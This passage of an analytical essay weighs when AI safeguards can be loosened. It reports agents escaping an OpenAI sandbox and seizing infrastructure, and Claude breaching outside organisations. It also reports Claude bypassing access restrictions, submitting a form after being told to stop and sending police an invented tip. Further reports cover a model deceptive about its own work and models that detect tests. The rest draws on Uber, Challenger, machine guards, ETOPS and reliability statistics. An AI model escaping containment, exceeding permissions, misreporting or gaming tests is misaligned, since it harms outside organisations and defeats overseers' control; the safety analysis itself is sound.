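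OpenAI will keep this policy until improvements in its safeguards justify broader internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) points out that the company hasn't specified what those improvements would be. OpenAI may have good reasons for leaving this open, because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But without a stated condition, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI restored access because its safeguards had improved or because its researchers were tired of working without the live web, and OpenAI's managers may also find it hard to tell.

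### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, had made a similar mistake. OpenAI reported that Irregular intended to isolate a set of hacking exercises from the internet, but a configuration error let the models get online.

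These cases are weak evidence of commercial pressure, because a company that misconfigures a sandbox hasn't decided to loosen it. Haste makes such errors more likely, but careful people make them too. For the affected organisations, the result is the same as if someone had removed the sandbox on purpose. The settings may look right to the people who chose them, so the reliable way to find the error is to check, before the real test starts, whether a model can get out.

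Anthropic responded much as OpenAI did. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also widened its search for problems beyond cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that Anthropic found. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and the recipients'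 system flagged the tip as spam.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases significantly less severe than the breaches it disclosed earlier. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic still extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations. Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began to fix or remove training environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

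Anthropic has said it must establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable before it lifts its restriction, whereas OpenAI has named no condition. But Anthropic hasn't given a number or a test for reliability, so its position is only a little firmer than OpenAI's. In testing, Anthropic's updated tools blocked all the reported cases, though the company already knew about those cases.

OpenAI cut internet access for training at nearly the same time as Anthropic cut it for evaluations. The timing may have made the restrictions easier to accept, since neither company has to fear that the other is gaining much from the live web. But the restrictions differ, and a third developer that adopts neither could still get ahead of both.

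### Trust, speed or ignorance

The breach is poor evidence that a long clean record makes people drop their safeguards. If OpenAI had neglected its safeguards because it trusted its models, its staff would probably have cited the models' good behaviour, but they had little to cite. OpenAI put the agents in a sandbox because it was testing how well they could hack, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never planned to release. On 27 June, the responders had just found agents breaking the rules.

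Complacency about cheating fits better. Developers often see agents cheat on tests, and the cheating rarely hurts anyone. OpenAI calls it a common problem and says that the vast majority of cases involve finding answers on public websites or in a codebase's history. Staff who are used to this could easily mistake an agents' message board for more harmless cheating, especially when a month of such activity had caused no visible damage. This would be normalization of deviance. But OpenAI hasn't described what its staff were thinking, so this is only a plausible guess.

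Pressure to do research quickly could explain the decision not to stop the run on 27 June and the restart on 7 July. Two days is very little time to find out how agents gained administrator control of a service, what else they did with it and what other routes they might have. A slower investigation might have found the team that had seen the message board in May. The same pressure could also explain why OpenAI ran the tests without monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the work it covers.

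None of this proves that anyone was in a hurry. A team that believes it has fixed a problem will restart quickly even without pressure. OpenAI hasn't mentioned a deadline or any discussion of the consequences of a delay. Its statement that its controls balanced security against utility refers to workloads that needed browsing or software packages. Without those, an agent may be unable to do a task at all, rather than just taking longer.

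In its own account, OpenAI puts more weight on ignorance of the threat. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Ignorance explains the design of the sandbox fairly well, but it explains the later decisions less well because staff had less excuse for underestimating the agents after each warning. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, yet it restarted the same kind of test two days later.

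OpenAI also caused some of its own ignorance. A company that doesn't monitor a test will know little about what agents do in it, and leaders who don't hear what their staff have found will underestimate the danger. A company would also rather blame ignorance than haste, because the public forgives ignorance more readily.

Comparing June with September helps to distinguish a desire to save time from a failure to understand the danger. In June, the run continued even though responders knew that agents were moving through OpenAI's network. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent asked a chatbot some questions. Both incidents were near misses at the time, meaning that they could have caused serious harm but had not. Competition between developers was presumably no weaker in September, so commercial pressure alone can't explain why OpenAI responded so differently.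 Its view of the danger had changed. But public scrutiny had also increased, and OpenAI's last breach had made international news, so it had reasons for caution besides a better understanding of the risk.

Pressure and ignorance can also reinforce each other. Someone who thinks a stray agent is harmless will see a day's delay as a waste, and ordinary impatience is enough to make her keep the run going. She might accept a two-week pause once she has seen what the agent can do.

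OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the reasons its on-call staff gave on 27 June and the reasoning behind the 7 July restart. Readers could then see whether staff weighed the research time they would lose, which would mean speed mattered, or wrote that agents do this sort of thing all the time, which would make habit the better explanation. METR and Redwood investigated the models' behaviour, so OpenAI's account is the main public source on its staff's decisions. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

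The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. There is even less public evidence about developers that have reported no such cases. They may have better safeguards, or they may not have reviewed their models' past activity.

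## What happened in other industries when a protection slowed the work?

OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to tell whether it kept its June test running out of haste or habit. Investigators of older accidents could interview staff, read internal memos and reconstruct events second by second. Three cases bear on AI safeguards: a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and the safety guards that factory workers bypass on their machines. Of the three, the factory guards are the most similar to an approval prompt.

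### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movements whenever the label changed, so it could not predict her path correctly. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

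The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes. Much of its criticism concerned the protections that should have caught them, including three that Uber had removed or weakened:

| Protection | What Uber did before the crash | Uber's reason | What Uber did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Left it on |
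| Emergency braking by Uber's own system | Suppressed it for one second, and ruled out hard braking that would only soften a crash | False alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres | Removed the delay and allowed braking to soften a crash |
| A second operator in the car | Went from two operators to one in September and October 2017 | It could run more test cars, and a new tablet had simplified note-taking | Went back to two |

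These reasons had some merit. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, so braking hard for no reason was also dangerous. But the radar conflict could be fixed. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Nine months later it was testing again with both systems on. Volvo also simulated the crash with its own braking active, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the Volvo system's performance somewhat.

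With the automatic braking disabled or delayed, Uber relied on the operator, who had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is consistent with the attention experiments.

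Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and could have caught this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But managers seldom looked at the video unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival, used two safety drivers, a stricter practice that Uber could have kept.

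The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The Tempe case is better evidence of what happens when a protection slows the work than of misplaced trust in a machine. Uber said it had moved to one operator so that it could run more cars, and didn't claim that the software had become reliable enough to justify the change. The safeguards also depended on each other. A one-second delay in braking is tolerable if an alert person is at the wheel, and a single operator is more tolerable if the car can brake for itself. Uber weakened both, which left it relying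 on an operator who was prone to fatigue and whom it rarely checked on.

### Taking the driver out

A company with good enough software may lose little by removing a safety driver who watches badly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has removed safety drivers and reports 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

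Waymo built that comparison itself, and it raises the human figure by 32% to account for injury crashes that drivers never report. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, though in Austin its overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

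Critics raise several objections in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking, the feature Uber switched off. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that the cars are safer on a limited scale but doubts that current data collection is good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. These objections don't overturn the institute's result for the places and years it studied, and the evidence seems to support Waymo's loosening of this protection by removing the driver.

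In May 2026, Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix how its cars handle construction sites, even though federal data showed no construction-site incidents in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

Tesla's record is harder to interpret. It launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counted nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, or an estimated one every 200,000 miles counting unreported crashes. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because federal rules make companies report any physical contact. Nine crashes is also a small sample. But a monitor was aboard each time,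 so the crash rate reflects the software and the monitor together.

Tesla started removing the monitors anyway, a change Elon Musk announced in December 2025. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, by March 2026 the number of cars running without a monitor had peaked at eight and apparently fallen to four, out of 37 in the city. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be operating without monitors by August. In November, Motorhead (2026), a persistent critic of the company, interpreted the latest federal reports as showing robotaxi crashes growing faster than miles in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. An independent study like the one on Waymo would be much stronger evidence than either Musk's optimism or Motorhead's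 interpretation.

Human intervention did not always prevent crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Two happened after a remote operator took over the driving, and in one of them the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Other robotaxi companies mostly have remote staff advise the software rather than drive.

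### How damaged seals became normal

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers had assumed that the gas would never damage them, but it had done so on some flights since the shuttle's second, in 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book behind the term normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan rejected the usual explanation, that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed their own procedures, and that those procedures had gradually turned a warning into an accepted condition. She described a sequence that they repeated over several years:

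1. Engineers found damage that the design did not predict.
2. They formally acknowledged it as an increased risk.
3. They reviewed the evidence. Tests showed that a ring would still seal with deeper erosion than they had seen, and they expected the second ring to work if the first failed.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, which gave the next review another success to cite.

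The damage they accepted grew. In 1984, soot showed that gas had passed a primary ring. In April 1985, gas burned completely through one primary ring and eroded the backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches but waived it for every later flight. Engineers also kept citing the backup ring even though NASA had stopped classifying it as dependable in 1982.

Before the Challenger accident, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was happening that nobody understood.

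On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints worked poorly in the cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Including the flights without damage made the link obvious. All four launches with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers also had to prove that a launch would be unsafe, when normally they had to show that it would be safe.

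In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure mattered mainly because it shaped which objections people considered reasonable. Compliance checks would have found little wrong, since the waivers were all in order. Documenting each exception to an AI safeguard may therefore not stop the exceptions from accumulating.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in 2025. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he argues that companies increasingly let the output of language models trigger consequential actions, even though the models don't reliably follow instructions, especially under prompt injection. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so temporary shortcuts become the baseline and companies take the lack of a successful attack as proof of good security. He points out that vendors promote their agents while warning users that an agent could compromise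 their computer. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shared the worry and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm.

Rehberger describes the drift well, but the comparison with NASA is loose in three places. NASA departed from a written expectation about its own hardware, whereas many companies that deploy agents never had a rule to depart from, so what he calls normalization is often just over-reliance. NASA also had physical evidence of a failing seal after repeated flights, while a company whose agent nobody has attacked may have no warning signs to explain away. Finally, prompt injection is a deliberate attack, unlike an O-ring failure. It could stay rare for years and then become common in a month because criminals had found a way to profit from it, which makes past success an even poorer guide than it was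 for the shuttle.

If habit explains why OpenAI let its June test run on, that case is a nearer match.

### Guards on factory machines

Many machines have a protective door with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens it. A worker who finds that this gets in the way can defeat a working switch by attaching a spare key or a magnet to it, so that the machine registers the door as closed and runs while it is open.

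Germany's statutory accident insurers, which pay for workplace injuries, studied the practice in a two-year project that led to *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, 2006) reports that the study drew on two surveys of more than 1,000 safety experts. It found that people bypass around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) adds that bypassing was widespread on newer machines as well as obsolete ones.

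A later survey, which ran from the end of 2019 to the summer of 2022, suggests that the problem persisted. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), it found tampering on more than a quarter of machines and attributed about 10,000 injuries a year to it, some of them fatal. The earlier survey counted devices and the later one counted machines, so comparing them can't show whether tampering declined. Both also rely on reports from safety specialists. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, recruited the 839 people in the later survey through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which may have attracted those who had seen the most tampering. Even if the true share were half as large, tampering would still be common.

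People bypass machine guards mostly for practical reasons. KANBrief explains that many machines offer no safe way to set them up, adjust them or find a fault. DGUV (2006) noted that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing the guard. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) attributes most tampering to protective designs that don't suit how people use the machine, so they experience the guard as harassment. EUROGIP reports that companies mostly tolerated the tampering that led to the injuries.

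Workers disable the guards on presses even though a press doesn't become less dangerous as it ages, so people don't need to see a hazard shrink before they disable the protection against it. They also do this when the hand at risk is their own, as it often is, whereas Herley's bank customers could expect somebody else to bear the loss. It seems to be enough that the guard gets in the way every day and injuries are rare. Greater reliability and losses that fall on outsiders would add to the pressure to relax AI safeguards, but the pressure would exist without them.

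According to DGUV, Lüken wanted manufacturers, safety-system designers, standards writers, operators and their managers all to take part in prevention. The insurers' proposals went beyond discipline to include training, changes to standards and a forum for sharing solutions. KANBrief describes reducing the incentive to tamper as most important. European machinery law gives designers a way to do this. It lets a machine run with its guard open in a special mode, provided that the dangerous parts move only while the operator holds down a control, and only under safer conditions, such as at low speed. The operator can then see what she is adjusting without bypassing the guard.

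The insurers have much better evidence of why people tamper than of what stops them. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* discusses solutions for two real cases of tampering, which is useful to engineers but much weaker evidence than a trial. Still, the advice fits what AI developers have learned themselves. People are tempted to switch off a sandbox if they can't install software in it. They have less reason to if it provides a checked copy of the packages they need, though OpenAI's package service shows that this access needs to be secured as carefully as the rest of the sandbox.

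### Pressure towards the edge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a general model of such cases in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

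People try out small changes all the time, and most are harmless. But managers cut costs to keep the work away from bankruptcy, and staff save effort to keep it away from overload. Both tend to move the work towards the third boundary. People can tell from their bills and tiredness how close they are to the first two, but they often can't see the third until they cross it. Safety rules and campaigns push the other way, and the work settles where the pressures balance until one of them changes.

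Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection could make the third boundary harder to see. When one layer fails or someone removes it, nothing happens, because the others still hold. The person who removed it concludes that it was unnecessary. Someone elsewhere may be drawing the same conclusion about another layer, and the safety of each person's shortcut depends on other shortcuts they don't know about. The Uber engineers who delayed the braking and the managers who removed the second operator were in roughly this position.

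He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to work near it. He expected a wider margin to help less, because the same pressures would use it up. For the online shop, this would mean adding another approval prompt and also telling engineers how many of the agent's actions the sandbox had blocked that week and what those actions would have done.

The model is conceptual, and nobody can measure how far a company is from the third boundary, so it is easy to fit to any accident afterwards. It is also little help in predicting when the counter-pressure will win, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. But it explains how an organisation can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should.

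*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people learn from near misses where the boundary of safe operation is, as they should. In the first study, students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

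In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier option, such as whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. The screens they published show that everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt that the danger was lower and chose the riskier option more often.

These were exercises with nothing at stake, and a real mission team would argue about the decision for longer. It is also reasonable to learn something from surviving a hazard when nobody knows the odds, as is normal with a new AI agent. The experiments show a narrower error, because good luck made participants bolder even though they knew the odds.

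Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. They found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. This could partly explain why OpenAI responded differently in June and in September, when the Hugging Face breach was still recent.

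### Where AI differs

NASA flew essentially the same booster joint for nearly five years and had data from 24 flights, though it misread them. AI developers replace their models every few months. A company may extend its trust in one model to a successor it hasn't yet used, and even an accurate record of the old model may be out of date by the time anyone has analysed it. Each replacement is also an opportunity to test the safeguards again, which a slow drift never provides, but somebody has to decide to run those tests.

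Mistakes affect more people when a system is copied, because every copy has the same weaknesses. An attack that works on one AI agent may well work on thousands, and a developer that loosens a default loosens it for all the users who never open their settings. By contrast, a worker who bypasses a machine's guard endangers the people around that one machine, and two operators in separate cars are unlikely to look away at the same moment. Robotaxis also share weaknesses across vehicles, which is one reason to take Harkey's concern about large expansions seriously.

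An O-ring erodes the same way whether or not anyone plans to inspect it, but a model may behave differently when it is monitored. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well partly because it detects monitoring, a clean record under monitoring is little evidence of how it would behave once the monitoring stopped. Uber's operator is a better comparison here than any hardware, because people also behave differently when they think someone will watch the recording.

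Software has advantages too. A company can log every command an agent runs and every connection it attempts, including blocked ones, so it can count near misses that would go unnoticed in a factory. These logs, like the footage from Uber's cameras, help only if someone reviews them. A company can also restore a software safeguard much faster than a manufacturer can redesign a press. Restoring it won't recover data an agent has already sent to a stranger, but where mistakes are reversible, the company could loosen a safeguard on Monday, study the logs and restore it on Tuesday, an option NASA didn't have after the boosters were lit.

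## How good a record would justify loosening a safeguard?

Before a company loosens a safeguard, it needs to know how often the agent would do harm without it. Usually the company has only a record of work in which nothing went wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how long that record has to be, and for rare, very large losses the required record is discouragingly long. Aviation regulators and cancer researchers have still found ways to loosen some protections on good evidence.

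### The rule of three

Suppose that an agent's actions are independent of one another and that each has the same small chance p of doing harm. The chance that n actions in a row are all harmless is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

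(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent takes n independent actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A record of 30,000 harmless actions therefore supports a claim that the agent does harm less than once in 10,000 actions, and a record of 300,000 supports a claim of less than once in 100,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

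A company needs a longer record if it sees any failures. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure in n actions and 6.3/n after two, so a company that sees one harmful action needs about 47,000 actions to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

Under the break-even rule, the online shop's reviewer stopped being worth its cost when the agent's failure rate fell below 1 in 200,000, counting everyone's losses. The shop would need 600,000 clean actions to show that its agent was that reliable. At 2,000 actions a day, this would take 300 days, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. In the version where one harmful action in 1,000 costs $75 million, such a disaster happens once in 100 million actions. Showing that it was no more frequent would take 300 million clean actions, or about 410 years.

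### Failures too rare to test for

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need them to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

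Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a few million clean miles would be enough for those. A record can therefore show whether a system causes frequent, moderate harm long before it shows anything about rare disasters. Kalra and Paddock also point out that a car becomes harder to assess as it improves, because it produces fewer failures to count. The same is true of AI agents, so the evidence for loosening a safeguard gets scarcer as the pressure to loosen it grows.

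Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. But that figure assumes no fatal crashes, and a single one would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software and added cities during that time, so the miles didn't all test the same system.

Derek Jones, a software researcher, complained on an engineers' mailing list that such calculations rest on simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that assuming an unchanging car on unchanging roads is normally wrong, but that it describes the best possible case for a track record, so a claim that fails even in that case is far too optimistic.

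Lorenzo Strigini had made the underlying argument with Bev Littlewood more than 30 years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical systems on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They showed that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. On this basis, an engineer would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running safely for a billion more.

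Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the gains in reliability diminish as testing continues. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

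AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a million simulated actions overnight. Looking back at their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible. But they warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the program that marks the results can be trusted. For an AI agent, a million clean simulated actions are good evidence only to the extent that the simulation resembles real work and the grader can recognise harm. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect. Some readers had assumed they meant a fixed limit.

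### A record made under the safeguard

The rule of three assumes that people notice every failure, but with a safeguard in place, they often notice only the failures that get past it.

Suppose the shop's agent attempts 100 harmful actions in a million. The reviewer catches 80% of them, and the other 20 do damage. A manager who counts only the damage sees one harmful action in 50,000. If she removes the reviewer, all 100 do damage, so harm rises fivefold although the agent hasn't changed. In general, removing a safeguard that catches a share c of harmful actions multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − c):

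| Share caught by the safeguard | Harm after removing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as much |
| 80% | 5 times as much |
| 90% | 10 times as much |
| 99% | 100 times as much |

The more harmful actions a safeguard blocks, the more the damage rate understates how often the agent attempts harm. If 30,000 actions pass without damage under a reviewer that catches 80% of harmful ones, the damage rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the agent could still be attempting harm once in 2,000 actions. Showing that it attempts harm less than once in 10,000 actions would take 150,000 actions without damage under the same reviewer.

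The shop can do much better by counting attempted harmful actions, including those the reviewer blocked. It has to exclude false alarms and allow for the attempts the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions and has blocked 80 of them, the agent attempted about 100. The shop can estimate the catch rate by planting harmful actions, as Anthropic did with its testers.

Developers of self-driving cars have long done something similar. Kalra and Paddock note that test cars almost always carried an operator ready to take over, and that after an intervention engineers could work out what the car would have done without it. A company could likewise run a blocked command in a disposable copy of its systems to see what damage it would do.

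Some of a safeguard's effects won't show up in any log. If a closed network stops an agent at its first step, there is no record of what the agent would have done later. A model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring may leave no blocked attempts to count.

### When the next actions are unlike the last

Even if every harmful action has been counted, the rule of three applies to future actions only if they carry the same risk as past ones. The rule also assumes that trials are independent, and actions within a session are not. An agent that has misunderstood its task may take 50 harmful actions in a row, so 30,000 actions from 300 sessions may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. If no session included a harmful action, 300 trials would support only the claim that at most about one session in 100 goes wrong.

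One model version's record may not hold for the next. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which is a good reason to repeat them for every version. A customer who loosened a safeguard because of the older model's record, and kept that setting for each new version, would have had no such check.

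Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much a run of successful products should raise trust in the next one. If n products in a row have met a standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models, the sixth has a one in seven chance of falling short. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. A repaired product may also differ in this way, since a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

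A record is also weaker evidence when a model is given new tasks or wider access. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. OpenAI attributes the added risk of its long-task model partly to persistence. A model that keeps working on a hard problem has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a record of ten-minute tasks leaves out most of them.

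An agent's record may include almost no attacks. If nobody has tried to hijack the shop's agent, a million clean actions provide no evidence about whether it would resist. Attackers may also wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing.

Finally, some models can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. By September, OpenAI's guidelines for its own training runs included tracking whether a model notices it is being tested and changes its behaviour, according to a Chinese news account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If a model recognises nine tests in ten, only 30,000 of 300,000 clean test actions may show how it ordinarily behaves, and the company may not know which ones.

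### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. The limit worked like an external safeguard, because it protected passengers however reliable the engines were. It was also expensive, because airlines had to fly longer routes or use aircraft with more engines. By the 1980s, jet engines were far more reliable than the piston engines regulators had written the rule for.

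The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) loosened it in stages under a programme known as ETOPS, short for extended-range twin-engine operations. It allowed diversions of up to 120 minutes in 1985, 180 minutes in 1988 and longer ones under rules it adopted in 2007. Its certification standards set a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns for each stage, measured across the world fleet of a given combination of aircraft and engine:

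| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

The FAA required engines to be more reliable when aircraft flew further from help, by enough to lower the risk of losing both engines even though diversions were longer. Suppose engines fail independently at the maximum rate allowed for 120-minute diversions. By a rough calculation, the chance per flight hour that one fails and the other also fails during the diversion is about 1 in 100 million. At the maximum rate allowed for 180-minute diversions, it is about 1 in 400 million.

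Regulators could do this without waiting for a crash because engine shutdowns can be measured and seldom hurt anyone. The standard route to approval called for at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. In that time, a fleet with the highest shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute approval would have had about five shutdowns to study. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally flew with the 120-minute limit for a year before it could move to 180. If its engines later shut down too often, it had to investigate and report to the FAA, which could withdraw the approval.

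The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines. In 2001, an Air Transat Airbus ran out of fuel over the Atlantic after a badly fitted part caused a leak in one engine and the crew unknowingly fed the leak with fuel from the other wing. The pilots glided to the Azores, and everyone survived. ETOPS rules restrict airlines from doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit, so that a single mistake is less likely to affect both.

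An AI agent and its automated reviewer can share weaknesses, especially if they come from the same family of models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this by comparing how often the reviewer misses the agent's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. If it misses 17% of planted flaws but 34% of the agent's, twice as many of the agent's flaws will get through as the company would expect from the planted ones. Buying the reviewer from a different vendor may not solve the problem, because models from different companies often learn from the same public data. Rule-based tools and mathematical proofs are less likely to share a model's weaknesses, but they cover only certain kinds of flaw.

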